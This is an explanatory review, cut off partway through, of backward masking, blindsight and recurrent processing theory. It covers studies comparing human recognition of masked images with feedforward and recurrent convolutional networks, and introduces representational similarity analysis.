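# Reproducing visual masking and blindsight in artificial vision networks

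## Backward masking, blindsight and recurrent processing theory

In backward masking and blindsight, people respond to images they say they have not seen. In backward masking, an experimenter shows a picture for a few hundredths of a second, then another soon after, and the viewer often fails to recognise the first picture or denies that there was one. In blindsight, a person with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the cortical area that most input from the eyes reaches first, reports seeing nothing in part of the visual field. When pressed to guess, the person can often say where a light was or which way a line was tilted. Much of the evidence about what human vision can do without consciousness comes from these two conditions.

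Researchers have tried to reproduce visual masking and blindsight in artificial neural networks that recognise images. Some compare the networks' mistakes with those of people looking at masked pictures. Others show masks to the networks, or disable part of a trained network to imitate a brain injury. Much of the interest in this work comes from recurrent processing theory, developed mainly by Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam. Lamme ties conscious vision to loops of activity within the visual cortex. Engineers can build networks with or without loops, so the theory seems relevant to machines as well as brains.

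### A masking trial

Suppose a volunteer is looking at a cross in the middle of a screen. A photograph of a dog, the target, appears for 17 milliseconds (ms), one frame on a 60 Hz monitor, and then the screen goes blank for 33 ms. A mask, such as a patch of jumbled texture, then appears in the same place for a few tenths of a second. The volunteer chooses between "dog" and "cat", and may also rate how clearly the animal was visible. The time from the start of the target to the start of the mask is the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), which here is 17 + 33 = 50 ms. Some experimenters report the blank gap instead (here 33 ms), and a reader who mistakes the gap for the SOA will think the mask came earlier than it did. For instance, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports an early mask that started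 17 ms after the target disappeared and a late mask that started 600 ms after it disappeared.

A mask can overlap the target's contours, as in pattern masking, or lie close beside them, as in metacontrast masking. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, metacontrast masking is strongest when the mask appears about 100 ms after the target in daylight viewing, and it vanishes when the two appear together. If the mask worked only by blurring into the target, masking would be strongest when they appeared together. So some of the target's processing is apparently still under way about 100 ms after the target appears, and a later image can disrupt it.

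Masks also differ greatly in strength. Xie and colleagues' volunteers still chose correctly between two alternatives on about 79% of trials with the early mask and about 88% with the late one. Other experimenters adjust the mask until people do no better than chance, and only this stronger masking makes a target invisible by every test.

### Measuring sensitivity and confidence

The proportion of correct answers is a poor guide to what someone can see, because it mixes the ability to tell stimuli apart with the willingness to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates the two. Its measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), compares how often an observer says "yes" when the target is present (the hit rate) and when it is absent (the false-alarm rate). The experimenter converts each rate into standard-deviation units on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. An observer who says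 "yes" on 84% of target trials and 16% of blank trials has a d′ of about 2. So does a more cautious observer who says "yes" on only 50% of target trials and about 2% of blank trials. A d′ of zero means the observer's answers carry no information about whether the target was present.

Meta-d′ applies the same idea to confidence. After each answer the observer rates how sure they are, and the experimenter measures how well those ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an observer with ideal insight into their own evidence would need to produce ratings that good. For an observer with a d′ of 2, a meta-d′ of 2 means that they made full use of the available evidence in judging their own answers, while a meta-d′ near zero means that they answer well but feel no surer when right than when wrong. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, called metacognitive efficiency, lets experimenters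 compare confidence between conditions that differ in difficulty. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by rival theorists, Stephen Fleming of University College London argues for such controls because, if an experiment lowers performance and awareness together, nobody can tell which of the two accounts for a change in the brain.

These measures yield two standards of invisibility. In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme (2020) counts a stimulus as fully invisible when d′ is zero, and as subjectively invisible when d′ is above zero but the person reports seeing nothing or is no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Lamme says that experimenters do not often reach a d′ of zero, so most masking and blindsight results meet only the weaker, subjective standard.

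### The feedforward sweep and recurrence

When an image reaches the retina, signals travel to V1 and then through a series of further visual areas. This first pass is called the feedforward sweep. According to Lamme (2006), in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, it takes about 10 ms for each level of the visual cortex and 100 to 150 ms for the whole brain, by which time motor areas are already preparing possible responses. From their first impulses, cells along the way respond selectively to motion, depth, colour or shape, and some to faces.

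Recurrence begins when earlier activity starts to influence later activity. It can be lateral, between cells within one area, or top-down, from a later area back to an earlier one. For example, an area whose cells respond to whole shapes can send signals back to V1, where each cell responds only to a small patch of the image.

Recordings show the difference with a display that Lamme has used for much of his career. It is a field of short line segments that all slant one way, except in a square region where they slant the other way. People see a square on a background. A single V1 cell receives direct input from only a few segments, and its first burst of activity is the same whether they belong to the square or the background. Later the cell fires more strongly if they belong to the square. Nothing in the cell's own patch distinguishes the two cases, so the extra activity has to come from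 other cells, through lateral or top-down connections. Lamme reports that in monkeys under anaesthesia, the first burst survives but the later enhancement disappears.

### Recurrent processing theory and its evidence

The theory took shape in Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*. They concluded from the latencies of cells in many visual areas that the feedforward sweep rapidly groups combinations of features for which the visual brain has fixed wiring, but is "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness". They proposed that in many cases a stimulus enters consciousness only after recurrent processing. Lamme makes a stronger claim in later papers. In Mudrik and colleagues, he distinguishes a shallow sweep confined to visual areas, a deep sweep that reaches frontal areas, local recurrence among visual areas, and widespread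 recurrence that includes the frontal and parietal cortex. He holds that the sweep is unconscious however far it travels, that local recurrence is enough for a conscious visual experience, and that widespread recurrence adds the ability to remember and report it.

The best-known human evidence comes from masking. In *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex*, Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2007) recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) while volunteers tried to detect a texture-defined square of the kind just described. On some trials a mask followed, and detection fell to chance. Early activity in the visual areas beyond V1 appeared whether or not the volunteers could detect the square, but the later signals that researchers usually attribute to recurrence (or "reentrant processing", an older name for it) were absent under the mask. Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme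 concluded that masking works at least partly by disrupting recurrence. Because detection was at chance, the result meets the strict standard of invisibility, which few results do. Scalp electrodes cannot follow a signal from one area back to another, so the link between the late signals and recurrence is inferred from their timing and from what is known about the display.

Recordings inside the brain also support this. Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001), in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, found that when monkeys missed a stimulus they usually detected, the part of the V1 response later than 100 ms was selectively weaker, even though no mask was used.

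Magnetic pulses over the back of the head give a cruder but more direct test, since they disturb the cortex itself. Breitmeyer (2008), in *Visual masking*, reviews experiments in which people identified letters while a single pulse arrived at varying times. Identification dropped most when the pulse came 30 ms before the letter or 100 ms after it. Like the experimenters, Breitmeyer attributes the early dip to disruption of the feedforward sweep and the late one to disruption of feedback from higher areas.

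If masks spare the feedforward sweep, they should not affect responses fast enough to depend on it alone. *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking* (Crouzet, Overgaard and Busch, 2014) tested this with eye movements towards a target. Masking lowered performance overall, but the fastest eye movements were as accurate as they were without a mask. Lowering the target's contrast, which weakens the sweep from the start, made even the fastest eye movements less accurate.

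The newest data match this timing. Xie and colleagues could tell from volunteers' EEG which of 24 objects a person was looking at from about 70 ms onwards, with both the early and the late mask. Decoding became more accurate for the late mask at 110 ms, and the gap was widest at 230 ms. These results date recurrence only if the early mask disrupts it and leaves the feedforward sweep alone. Xie and colleagues assume that it does, but researchers still dispute how masks work.

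All of this supports a link between recurrence and seeing, but it gives less support to the claim that *local* recurrence is enough, because a mask that stops activity from looping within visual cortex also stops the later stages of processing. Separating the two requires a case in which local recurrence occurs but the later stages fail. Lamme's favourite example, which he describes in Mudrik and colleagues, is a 2017 experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort with Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs suggest a triangle that is not drawn. Fahrenfort compared masking with the attentional blink, a lapse of about half a second in which people who have just picked out one target miss the next. The neural trace of the illusory triangle disappeared under masking but remained during the blink, although people often failed to report the figure.

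The volunteers' reports cannot settle whether they were conscious of the triangle during the blink. Lamme would give neural measurements equal standing with reports. Since recurrence is present whenever people clearly see something and absent when they clearly do not, he would count the doubtful cases as conscious too. "We could even define consciousness as recurrent processing," he writes. This goes beyond what any masking experiment can show, and critiques such as *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) question both whether recurrence is necessary for consciousness and whether it is sufficient.

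Two rival families of theory place consciousness later in processing. In global neuronal workspace theory, chiefly advocated by Stanislas Dehaene, a stimulus becomes conscious when a widespread network of neurons, prominent in the frontal and parietal cortex, suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain, making it available for memory, speech and deliberate action. On this view the triangle in the blink is "preconscious", ready for access but not yet experienced. In higher-order theories, which Fleming defends in Mudrik and colleagues, a visual representation is conscious only if the brain also monitors or represents that representation, for instance by tracking how reliable it is. Advocates of all three views can accept that masked stimuli go unseen, but they disagree about which of the processes missing under a mask explains why.

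### Blindsight

The modern study of blindsight began with Helen, a rhesus monkey whose V1 the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz had removed. A year after the operation, she seemed completely blind. Weiskrantz's doctoral student Nicholas Humphrey, who tells the story in *Phenomenal consciousness*, sat with her and offered treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, and seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. Nobody could ask Helen what, if anything, this was like for her.

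Weiskrantz could ask his human patient DB what he saw. DB had lost part of V1 and with it the sight of half the visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the first tests. When DB moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, they landed only roughly in the right place. When he pointed with a finger instead, he was clearly accurate, especially with larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* recounts how Weiskrantz later introduced what he called commentary keys. After each forced guess, the patient pressed a key to indicate whether they had seen anything. This recorded both performance and report on every trial, and later experiments on unconscious vision have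 largely kept this method.

Other patients can detect movement or flicker, distinguish facial expressions, or turn a hand to match the slant of a line they say is not there. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, separate type I blindsight, in which patients report no awareness, from type II, in which they report a feeling that something happened, but one unlike ordinary sight. Researchers still dispute whether blindsight is unconscious vision or badly degraded conscious vision, which *Seeing without Seeing?* proposes for one patient.

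Any network that imitates the residual ability should also reproduce its limits. Lamme notes that human patients never act on unseen stimuli spontaneously, even after long training, and use the ability only when an experimenter makes them guess. The ability also seems to be outside deliberate control. Derrien and colleagues cite a test in which GY, another much-studied patient, had to give the opposite of the correct answer, for example "right" to an arrow pointing left. Without awareness, he could do the ordinary version of the task but performed at chance on the reversed version.

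Without V1, visual information must reach the rest of the visual cortex by another route, and anatomists have two main candidates. One runs from the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay in the thalamus that normally supplies V1, straight to later visual areas, particularly the motion area hMT+. The other runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps steer the eyes, and then through the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus.

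Ajina, Pestilli and colleagues (2015), in *Human blindsight is mediated by an intact geniculo-extrastriate pathway*, traced these fibres in 17 patients with V1 damage and 9 healthy people, and linked blindsight to an intact path from the LGN to hMT+. A later imaging study, *Blindsight relies on a functional connection between hMT+ and the lateral geniculate*, found a functional connection between those two areas in patients with blindsight but not in patients without it, although the second group had kept their links to the pulvinar and colliculus. Work in monkeys, however, supports the route through the colliculus. Derrien and colleagues report that two macaques lost some of their blindsight when experimenters suppressed the pulvinar or blocked its input from the colliculus. The human studies concentrated on motion, and different abilities may well depend on different routes.

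Blindsight matters to recurrent processing theory because much of the top-down recurrence in vision ends in V1. When V1 is destroyed, signals can still pass forward through the later visual areas by routes that bypass it, but those areas can no longer exchange signals with V1, their main connection for recurrence. This fits the theory without confirming it. Lamme himself lists other interpretations of the lesion, including that conscious vision resides in V1 itself.

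### Networks with and without loops

The artificial counterparts of these systems start with the convolutional network, which takes in an image as an array of numbers and outputs a score for each category it has learned, such as "dog" or "cat". In the first layer, a small filter slides across the image. The filter is a grid of weights, say 3 × 3, set by training. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so a filter that matches a vertical edge gives a large value wherever one appears. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's output, and units in the late layers respond to complex shapes and parts of objects. In the standard design, activity runs only from image to scores, so the network is a natural model of the feedforward sweep.

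A residual network is a variant that can be far deeper. Each block of layers adds its result to its own input, so an input x produces the output x + F(x), where F is the function the block has learned. The shortcut that carries x past the block makes deep networks easier to train. Because the shortcut leads forwards, the network is still feedforward.

A recurrent network has genuine loops. Its basic update is

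h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1)).

Here x(t) is the input at time step t, and h(t) is the activity of the units at that step. The weights W apply to the input, and the weights U apply to the units' own activity from the previous step. The function f is a simple one that, for instance, sets negative values to zero. If U connects units within one layer, the recurrence is lateral. Top-down recurrence requires another term for the previous activity of a later layer. Without U, the activity at each step would depend only on the current input.

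A single unit is enough to see how this works. Let the input contribute 1 at every step, let U be 0.5, and let f leave its argument unchanged. Then

h(t) = 0.5·h(t−1) + 1.

Starting from 0, the first step gives 0.5·0 + 1 = 1, the second gives 0.5·1 + 1 = 1.5, and the third gives 0.5·1.5 + 1 = 1.75. Further steps would approach 2.

Three separate units can also be connected in a chain with no loop, each halving the number it receives and adding 1. If the first unit receives 0, the three output 1, 1.5 and 1.75 in turn. This is called unrolling: any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a deeper feedforward network in which every layer repeats the same weights. The two give the same output for every input, but only the loop has a unit that acts on its own past. Each step can also be written in residual form, as the old value plus a correction, because 0.5·h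 + 1 equals h + (1 − 0.5·h). A residual network whose blocks all share one set of weights is therefore an unrolled recurrent network.

Unrolling makes a successful imitation harder to interpret. Suppose that a network stopped after one step makes the mistakes that people make at an SOA of 50 ms, or that a network with its first stage disabled still guesses the position of a light while its confidence signal goes flat. In a person, the experimenter would compare such a state with ordinary seeing and call it an unconscious condition, meaning that the brain processes the stimulus but the person does not experience it. That description assumes that ordinary seeing involves experience, which the mask or lesion removes. Nobody has shown that a network has any such experience, so it is unclear whether a network that reproduces these effects provides an unconscious condition in a machine or only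 a model of how well people perform.

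## Do recurrent networks match the errors of people shown masked images?

The simplest way to compare masked vision with artificial networks is to show masks only to the people. Experimenters flash pictures at volunteers, follow some of the pictures with a mask, and give several networks all the pictures without masks. They then check which network performs most like people with the mask and which performs most like people without it.

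The reasoning assumes that a mask stops recurrence but spares the feedforward sweep, and that a feedforward network with few layers does roughly the work of that sweep. People shown masked pictures would then have only the sweep to work with, and should make the same errors as the network. Without a mask, recurrence can continue, and people's errors should be more like those of networks with loops or many more layers. The difference between masked and unmasked viewing should be largest for pictures that the sweep handles badly, such as those of half-hidden objects.

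### Masks and degraded pictures

Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012), in *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, tested the human half of this reasoning. They analysed data from 16 students who sorted pictures of cannons, cars, fish, guns, keys and trumpets into those six categories. Each picture appeared for 100 ms. On masked trials, a jumble of patches from other pictures then replaced it for another 100 ms, so the SOA was 100 ms. Some objects were fairly clear, while others lay under many more soft grey discs or had only a quarter of their original contrast.

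The mask lowered accuracy even for the clear pictures, but it lowered accuracy more when the object was heavily covered (p = 0.03) or faint (p < 0.001). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if covering or fading the object did not change the mask's effect. The evidence is therefore much stronger for faint objects than for covered ones.

Wyatte and colleagues had predicted this result from a network in which later stages send activity back to earlier ones, strengthening the signals that a degraded picture leaves weak. This strengthening is largely over by the time the mask arrives if the picture is clear, but the mask cuts it short if the picture is degraded. When the researchers removed the feedback connections, the network's activity levelled off soon after its first responses, and extra time brought little improvement. They also showed masks to the network itself,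 unlike the later studies described below.

Wyatte and colleagues discuss another possible explanation for the human results. In an older account of masking, signals from the mask travel along a faster channel than signals from the target, catch up with them and inhibit them. A mask could then impair recognition without disrupting recurrent processing, and weak signals from a faint or covered object might well be affected most.

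### Backgrounds of rising complexity

In *On the necessity of recurrent processing during object recognition* (2020, published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2021), Seijdel, Loke and colleagues made recognition harder by changing only the background. They cut 120 objects out of photographs, 24 each of birds, cats, fire hydrants, frisbees and suitcases, and pasted each object onto four backgrounds, one plain grey and the others scrambled photographs of low, medium and high complexity. The high-complexity backgrounds had many edges scattered without much order. Because every object appeared on every background, the objects could not explain differences in recognition between backgrounds.

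Volunteers saw each of the 480 pictures twice, once with a mask and once without. Each picture appeared for 34 ms. On masked trials, five scrambled patterns followed immediately for 100 ms each, and on the other trials the screen went blank for the same 500 ms. Seijdel and colleagues used data from 40 people to choose their analysis methods, then repeated the experiment with 20 more.

Without the mask, people chose the right category on 96–97% of trials, whatever the background (chance was 20%). With the mask, accuracy in both groups of volunteers fell as the background became more complex. This seems to match the prediction that the sweep is enough to recognize an isolated object, but separating an object from clutter requires recurrence.

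Seijdel and colleagues are more cautious. Complex backgrounds might make objects harder to recognise with or without a mask, but the unmasked task may have been too easy to show this, since people scored 96–97% on it. They accept that they cannot attribute the decline under the mask to a loss of recurrence from the human scores alone, so they also rely on brain recordings and networks.

The networks came from two families, CORnet and ResNet. The CORnets have four stages, which stand for the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where cells respond to whole objects. CORnet-Z is feedforward, CORnet-RT adds recurrence within each stage, and CORnet-S combines recurrence with shortcuts like those of a residual network. ResNet-10, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are feedforward residual networks named for their number of layers. Seijdel and colleagues started from networks already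 trained on large collections of photographs and fine-tuned each design on the five categories ten times.

A complex background reduced accuracy less in the recurrent CORnet-S than in CORnet-Z. It also reduced accuracy less in the deeper ResNet-34 than in ResNet-10, neither of which has recurrent connections. The results show that more processing helps with clutter, and that either recurrence or depth can supply it. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, another paper led by Seijdel, likewise concludes that a very deep feedforward network can represent an object separately from its background.

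In *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks' ability to capture recurrent processing*, Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2022) compared the human scores from this experiment with those of networks covering a wider range of depths. They trained residual networks with 4, 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers, each from ten random starting points. ResNet-34 scored close to 100% on every background, as people did without the mask. ResNet-10's accuracy fell on the medium and high backgrounds, as people's did with the mask. Loke and colleagues conclude that masking makes people, who otherwise perform like a deep network, perform like a shallower one.

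This is the clearest statement of the idea, but the match is loose, because it concerns average accuracy on four backgrounds, which many different systems could reproduce. ResNet-4 and ResNet-6 did badly on every background, even plain grey, although as the shallowest networks they would seem the best candidates for a bare feedforward sweep. People shown masked images resembled a network of medium depth, and the reasoning gives no way to predict which depth that should be.

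### Seventeen kinds of picture and fifteen networks

A stricter comparison needs more kinds of difficulty, networks matched for size, and a look at which mistakes people and networks make. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, supplied all three. They used 80 grey-scale objects, ten from each of eight categories: person, cat, bird, tree, banana, bus, building and fire hydrant. Each object appeared in a control version on plain grey and in 16 altered versions:

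| Alteration | Versions |
|---|---|
| Cluttered background | 2: light or heavy |
| Black blobs over the object | 4: 40% or 80% hidden, by many small or a few large blobs |
| Parts of the object deleted | 4: 40% or 80% missing, in many small or a few large pieces |
| A full cover with holes in it | 4: 40% or 80% hidden, with many small or a few large holes |
| Scrambling | 2: only the coarse structure or only the fine detail left intact |

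The volunteers did the task online. They saw a picture for 50 ms, followed by either a scrambled pattern for 300 ms or a blank screen, and then chose one of the eight categories. Maniquet and colleagues excluded 13 of the 231 participants for averaging less than 70% correct. To keep sessions to about half an hour, they divided the conditions among six experiments, and each person took part in only one. The masked and unmasked scores therefore come from different people, except for the unmasked control pictures, which everyone saw.

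The mask lowered accuracy overall. Maniquet and colleagues then divided the 17 conditions at an average accuracy of 90%. The drop was significant in the eight hard conditions (p = 0.002) but not in the nine easy ones (p = 0.2). As in Seijdel's experiment, scores above 90% leave little room for an effect to appear, so this does not show that masking has no effect on easy pictures. The mask lowered accuracy more in conditions where people took longer to answer (correlation r = 0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1). Maniquet and colleagues regard slow answers and large drops in accuracy as two signs of the same need for recurrence, but general difficulty could produce both.

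*Behavioural markers of recurrent processing in the brain* (Maniquet and Op de Beeck, 2025), a shorter paper from the same laboratory, reports a similar pattern. Maniquet and Op de Beeck tested 85 people on pictures altered in four ways. For each alteration, masking impaired performance more than it did for the control pictures, and people answered more slowly.

How strongly such impairments point to recurrence depends on the timing of the masks. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) notes that masks can also disrupt feedforward processing, though at much shorter SOAs than those in its own experiments. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) estimates the timing by fitting a model of feedforward and feedback processing to human masking data. In the model, a mask that starts 40 ms or more after the target does not impair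 easy discriminations, but harder ones remain vulnerable until about 60 to 100 ms. Maniquet and colleagues used an SOA of 50 ms, which falls between these limits, and found, as the model would predict, that the mask impaired recognition of hard pictures but not easy ones. Seijdel's 34 ms is short enough that the mask could have interfered with easy recognition too. The limits come from a different task, involving an illusion of tilt, so they are only a rough guide to how masks affect the recognition of photographs.

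None of these masks made the targets invisible. Volunteers in the 2025 study averaged 89% correct overall and 87% in the hard conditions, while guessing among eight categories would give 12.5%. In all these experiments, volunteers chose a category but did not rate how clearly they had seen the object, so the scores measure how masking affects recognition but not whether anyone recognised an object without consciously seeing it.

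The 15 networks, nine of them recurrent, belonged to three families. The C family comes from CORnet, and the B family is another set of networks designed to resemble the visual cortex. In both families, L in a name stands for lateral recurrence and T for top-down recurrence, so BLT is the B network with both. CS is CORnet-S, and two other C networks have recurrence in only one stage, the first in one network and the last in the other. VGG11 and VGG16 are plain feedforward networks. Adding recurrence usually adds weights, so a recurrent network may do better just because it is bigger. To control for this, Maniquet and colleagues built two deeper feedforward networks, BD and CD, with about as many weights as BLT and CS.

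They fine-tuned each network 20 times on 32,000 ordinary photographs of the eight categories, then tested it on the control and altered pictures. All 20 versions of a network started from the same pre-trained network, so they show how much the results vary with fine-tuning, but not how much they would vary if all of the training were repeated.

### Accuracy follows size

The recurrent networks in each family generally beat their small feedforward baseline, but they had little or no advantage over feedforward networks of similar size. Across all 15 networks, accuracy rose with the number of weights (r = 0.69), and the correlation was stronger in the hard conditions (r = 0.75) than in the easy ones (r = 0.55). VGG16, which has no recurrence and about 110 million weights, was on average 10% more accurate than the others. When Maniquet and colleagues put size and architecture into one statistical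 model, they found a clear effect of size but no detectable effect of recurrence (p = 0.34).

Fifteen networks are few for such an analysis, and a single network as large and accurate as VGG16 can account for much of a correlation. The analysis could also have missed a small benefit of recurrence. *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* (2019) tested several recurrent designs on partly hidden objects and found that they outperformed feedforward networks. The 2025 results do show that, on the pictures where recurrence should have helped most, any benefit in these fifteen networks was too small to distinguish from the effect of network size.

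Different kinds of recurrence did not help with different kinds of picture either. A network with recurrence only in its first stage did not do relatively well with clutter, although it might be expected to, because recurrence in V1 helps the brain to separate figures from their background. The networks ranked in much the same order in every condition except two, in which a black cover hid 80% of the object. Maniquet and colleagues suspect that the large black areas caused problems of their own.

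### Difficulty and confusions

Two observers can have the same accuracy for different reasons, so Maniquet and colleagues also compared patterns of performance. They first tested whether the same conditions were difficult for networks and people by correlating each network's 17 accuracy scores with the 17 human scores. All the correlations were fairly high (above 0.65), and they were higher for larger networks. VGG16 had the highest, at 0.85. Within both the B and C families, the network that best matched people was a feedforward one, BD (0.77) and CD (0.80) respectively.

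Maniquet and colleagues then compared the mistakes made by people and networks. If a person and a network each recognise 80 of 100 cats, and the person labels the other 20 as birds while the network labels them as fire hydrants, then they are equally accurate but make different errors. A confusion matrix is a table of such responses, with a row for each category shown and a column for each category chosen. They left out the diagonal, which holds the correct answers, and correlated the remaining cells for people with those for each network.

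Recurrence appeared to worsen the match between the networks' category confusions and people's. Larger recurrent networks matched human confusions less well (r = −0.84), while size made no significant difference among feedforward networks (r = 0.36). More accurate recurrent networks were therefore more like people in which conditions were difficult for them, but less like people in which categories they mixed up.

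The drop comes mainly from two networks, CS and BLT, so it is limited evidence about recurrence in general. Maniquet and colleagues took the initial weights of CS from its original release, so its training differed from that of the networks they trained themselves. The B networks also received smaller images (128 × 128 pixels) than the C networks (224 × 224). Comparisons within a family avoid this difference in image size, and recurrence did not make the errors more human-like in those comparisons either.

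### Masked and unmasked trials apart

All these comparisons pool masked and unmasked trials. The original reasoning makes its sharpest prediction when the two are separated: recurrent networks should fit people better without the mask, when human recurrence is intact, and small feedforward networks should fit people better with it. Maniquet and colleagues repeated both analyses on each set of trials:

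| Correlation | Masked trials | Unmasked trials |
|---|---|---|
| Network size with agreement on difficulty | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recurrent networks with human confusions | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Feedforward networks with human confusions | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| One half of the human confusion data with the other | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Larger networks agreed better with people about which pictures were difficult, by about the same margin with and without the mask. This goes against the prediction that small networks would agree best with masked viewers, which should have held if the mask reduced people to something like a shallow network. It also does not fit easily with Loke and colleagues' conclusion that masked viewers perform like a shallower network. However, the two studies measured different things, and a mask can lower people's average accuracy to that of a small network without changing which pictures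 they find hard. Maniquet and colleagues also point out that their data were not ideal for finding a difference, because the order of difficulty for people was nearly the same with and without the mask.

Feedforward networks matched people's confusions better than recurrent networks did, both with and without the mask, even though recurrent networks should have been strongest without it. Two large feedforward networks, CD and VGG16, did about as well as the noise in the human data allows. The recurrent networks trailed by 0.15 on masked trials and 0.06 on unmasked ones, a narrowing that the reasoning predicts. Maniquet and colleagues describe the trends in the two sets of trials as similar and do not treat the narrowing as a finding. They are probably right not to, since the human confusion data are noisy (one half of the data predicts the other only moderately well) and largely come from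 different people with and without the mask. A larger experiment that showed every volunteer both kinds of trial could settle whether the narrowing is real.

### Why depth can replace recurrence

These studies give each network a still picture, let it finish, and score its final answer. A recurrent network has no special advantage here, because unrolling can turn its steps into ordinary layers. A feedforward network also has more freedom, since its weights can differ from layer to layer.

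This also makes it hard to compare the sizes of networks fairly. A layer that turns 64 grids of numbers into 64 new ones with 3 × 3 filters has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. Running that layer five times in a loop adds no weights. A feedforward network with five separate layers does the same amount of arithmetic but has 184,320 weights, five times as many. Maniquet and colleagues compared networks by number of weights. They note that recurrence would compare more favorably by number of units, the artificial counterpart of neurons, because it raises accuracy without adding units. The number of units may be more relevant to a brain, which has limited room for cells and cannot grow extra stages when a picture is hard.

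A match between unmasked people and ResNet-34 is therefore compatible with a brain that relies heavily on recurrence, but it isn't evidence that the brain does so. Brain recordings are ambiguous in the same way. *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* cites work in which both shallow recurrent networks and very deep feedforward networks reliably predicted the later responses of IT.

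The effects of recurrence might be clearer in how a network reaches its final answer than in the answer itself. A recurrent network gives an answer at every step, so experimenters can compare the number of steps it needs for a picture with the time people take. Maniquet and colleagues recorded answers at only one step, but they recommend looking more closely at how answers develop over time. They cite earlier work in which recurrent networks explained human reaction times better than feedforward networks of the same size.

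### Many networks compared with one brain interrupted

A mask shown after a picture changes the activity in the viewer's brain over the next few hundred milliseconds but leaves the connections as they were. Comparing ResNet-10 with ResNet-34 involves no such change, because they are separate networks with separately trained weights. ResNet-10 also differs from the first ten layers of ResNet-34, because its last layers were trained to produce a final answer, while the tenth layer of ResNet-34 only has to produce output that later layers can use. The two networks may rely on quite different features of the image, and a difference between their scores reflects all of these factors together.

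The networks in the 2025 study had no masked state either. Maniquet and colleagues ran each recurrent network for its full five steps and compared the same set of network answers with people's answers to masked and to unmasked images, so any difference in fit came entirely from the human answers. A mask might act on a brain by blurring into the target, inhibiting the target's signals on their way up, or colliding with activity on its way back down. The networks never received a mask, so nothing in them could correspond to any of these effects, and a network that matched the masked condition perfectly would fit all three accounts equally well. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to interfere with a single trained network while it processes a picture and compare its activity with that of the same network left undisturbed.

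## Comparing networks with brain recordings made under masking

Accuracy scores and confusions record only the final response to a picture, while brain recordings track the few hundred milliseconds before it, when a mask has its effect. If masks stop late activity and spare early activity, a small feedforward network should resemble the activity that remains under a mask, and networks with loops or more layers should also resemble the activity that the mask removes. To test this, researchers need a way to compare scalp voltages with network activations.

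### Representational similarity analysis

An EEG cap may record 64 voltages at a time and a network layer may produce many thousands of values, and nobody knows which unit, if any, corresponds to which electrode. *Representational geometry* explains how to compare the two without knowing this, using a method called representational similarity analysis. Researchers measure how differently the brain responds to each pair of images, do the same for the network, and compare only those two sets of differences.

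Suppose a volunteer looks at pictures of a dog, a cat and a bus. The analysis has four steps:

1. Record the pattern of voltages across the electrodes at a chosen moment, say 200 ms after each picture appears.
2. For each pair of pictures, correlate the two patterns and subtract the result from 1. Identical patterns give 0 and unrelated ones give 1.
3. Show the same pictures to the network and do the same with the activity of one layer.
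4. Correlate the brain's list of differences with the layer's list.

With invented numbers, the two lists might look like this:

| Pair | Brain at 200 ms | Network layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog and bus | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cat and bus | 0.8 | 0.7 |

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends comparing only the order of the values, since a model can rarely predict their exact size. Here the dog and the cat are the most similar pair in both lists, but the other two pairs are in opposite orders, so the rank correlation is 0.5 instead of 1. Three pairs are far too few for a real analysis, but 24 images give 276 pairs. Repeating the calculation for every moment and every layer shows when, and at which layer, the network most resembles the brain.

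Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation any model could reach with those data, called the noise ceiling. They usually base this estimate on how well one person's list agrees with the average list of a group.

A high correlation means two systems separate the same images to similar degrees, though they may do so by different steps. A recurrent network and its unrolled copy would produce identical lists, so this kind of analysis can't show which one a brain resembles.

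### Hard pictures and late activity

Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, studied objects hidden behind black circles. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Fifteen volunteers saw camels, deer, cars and motorcycles for 34 ms each, with 0%, 60% or 80% of the object covered. The pictures with 0% covered also contained circles, so the presence of circles alone could not explain a difference. On half the trials, a mask of synthetic textures followed the picture at an SOA of 51 ms.

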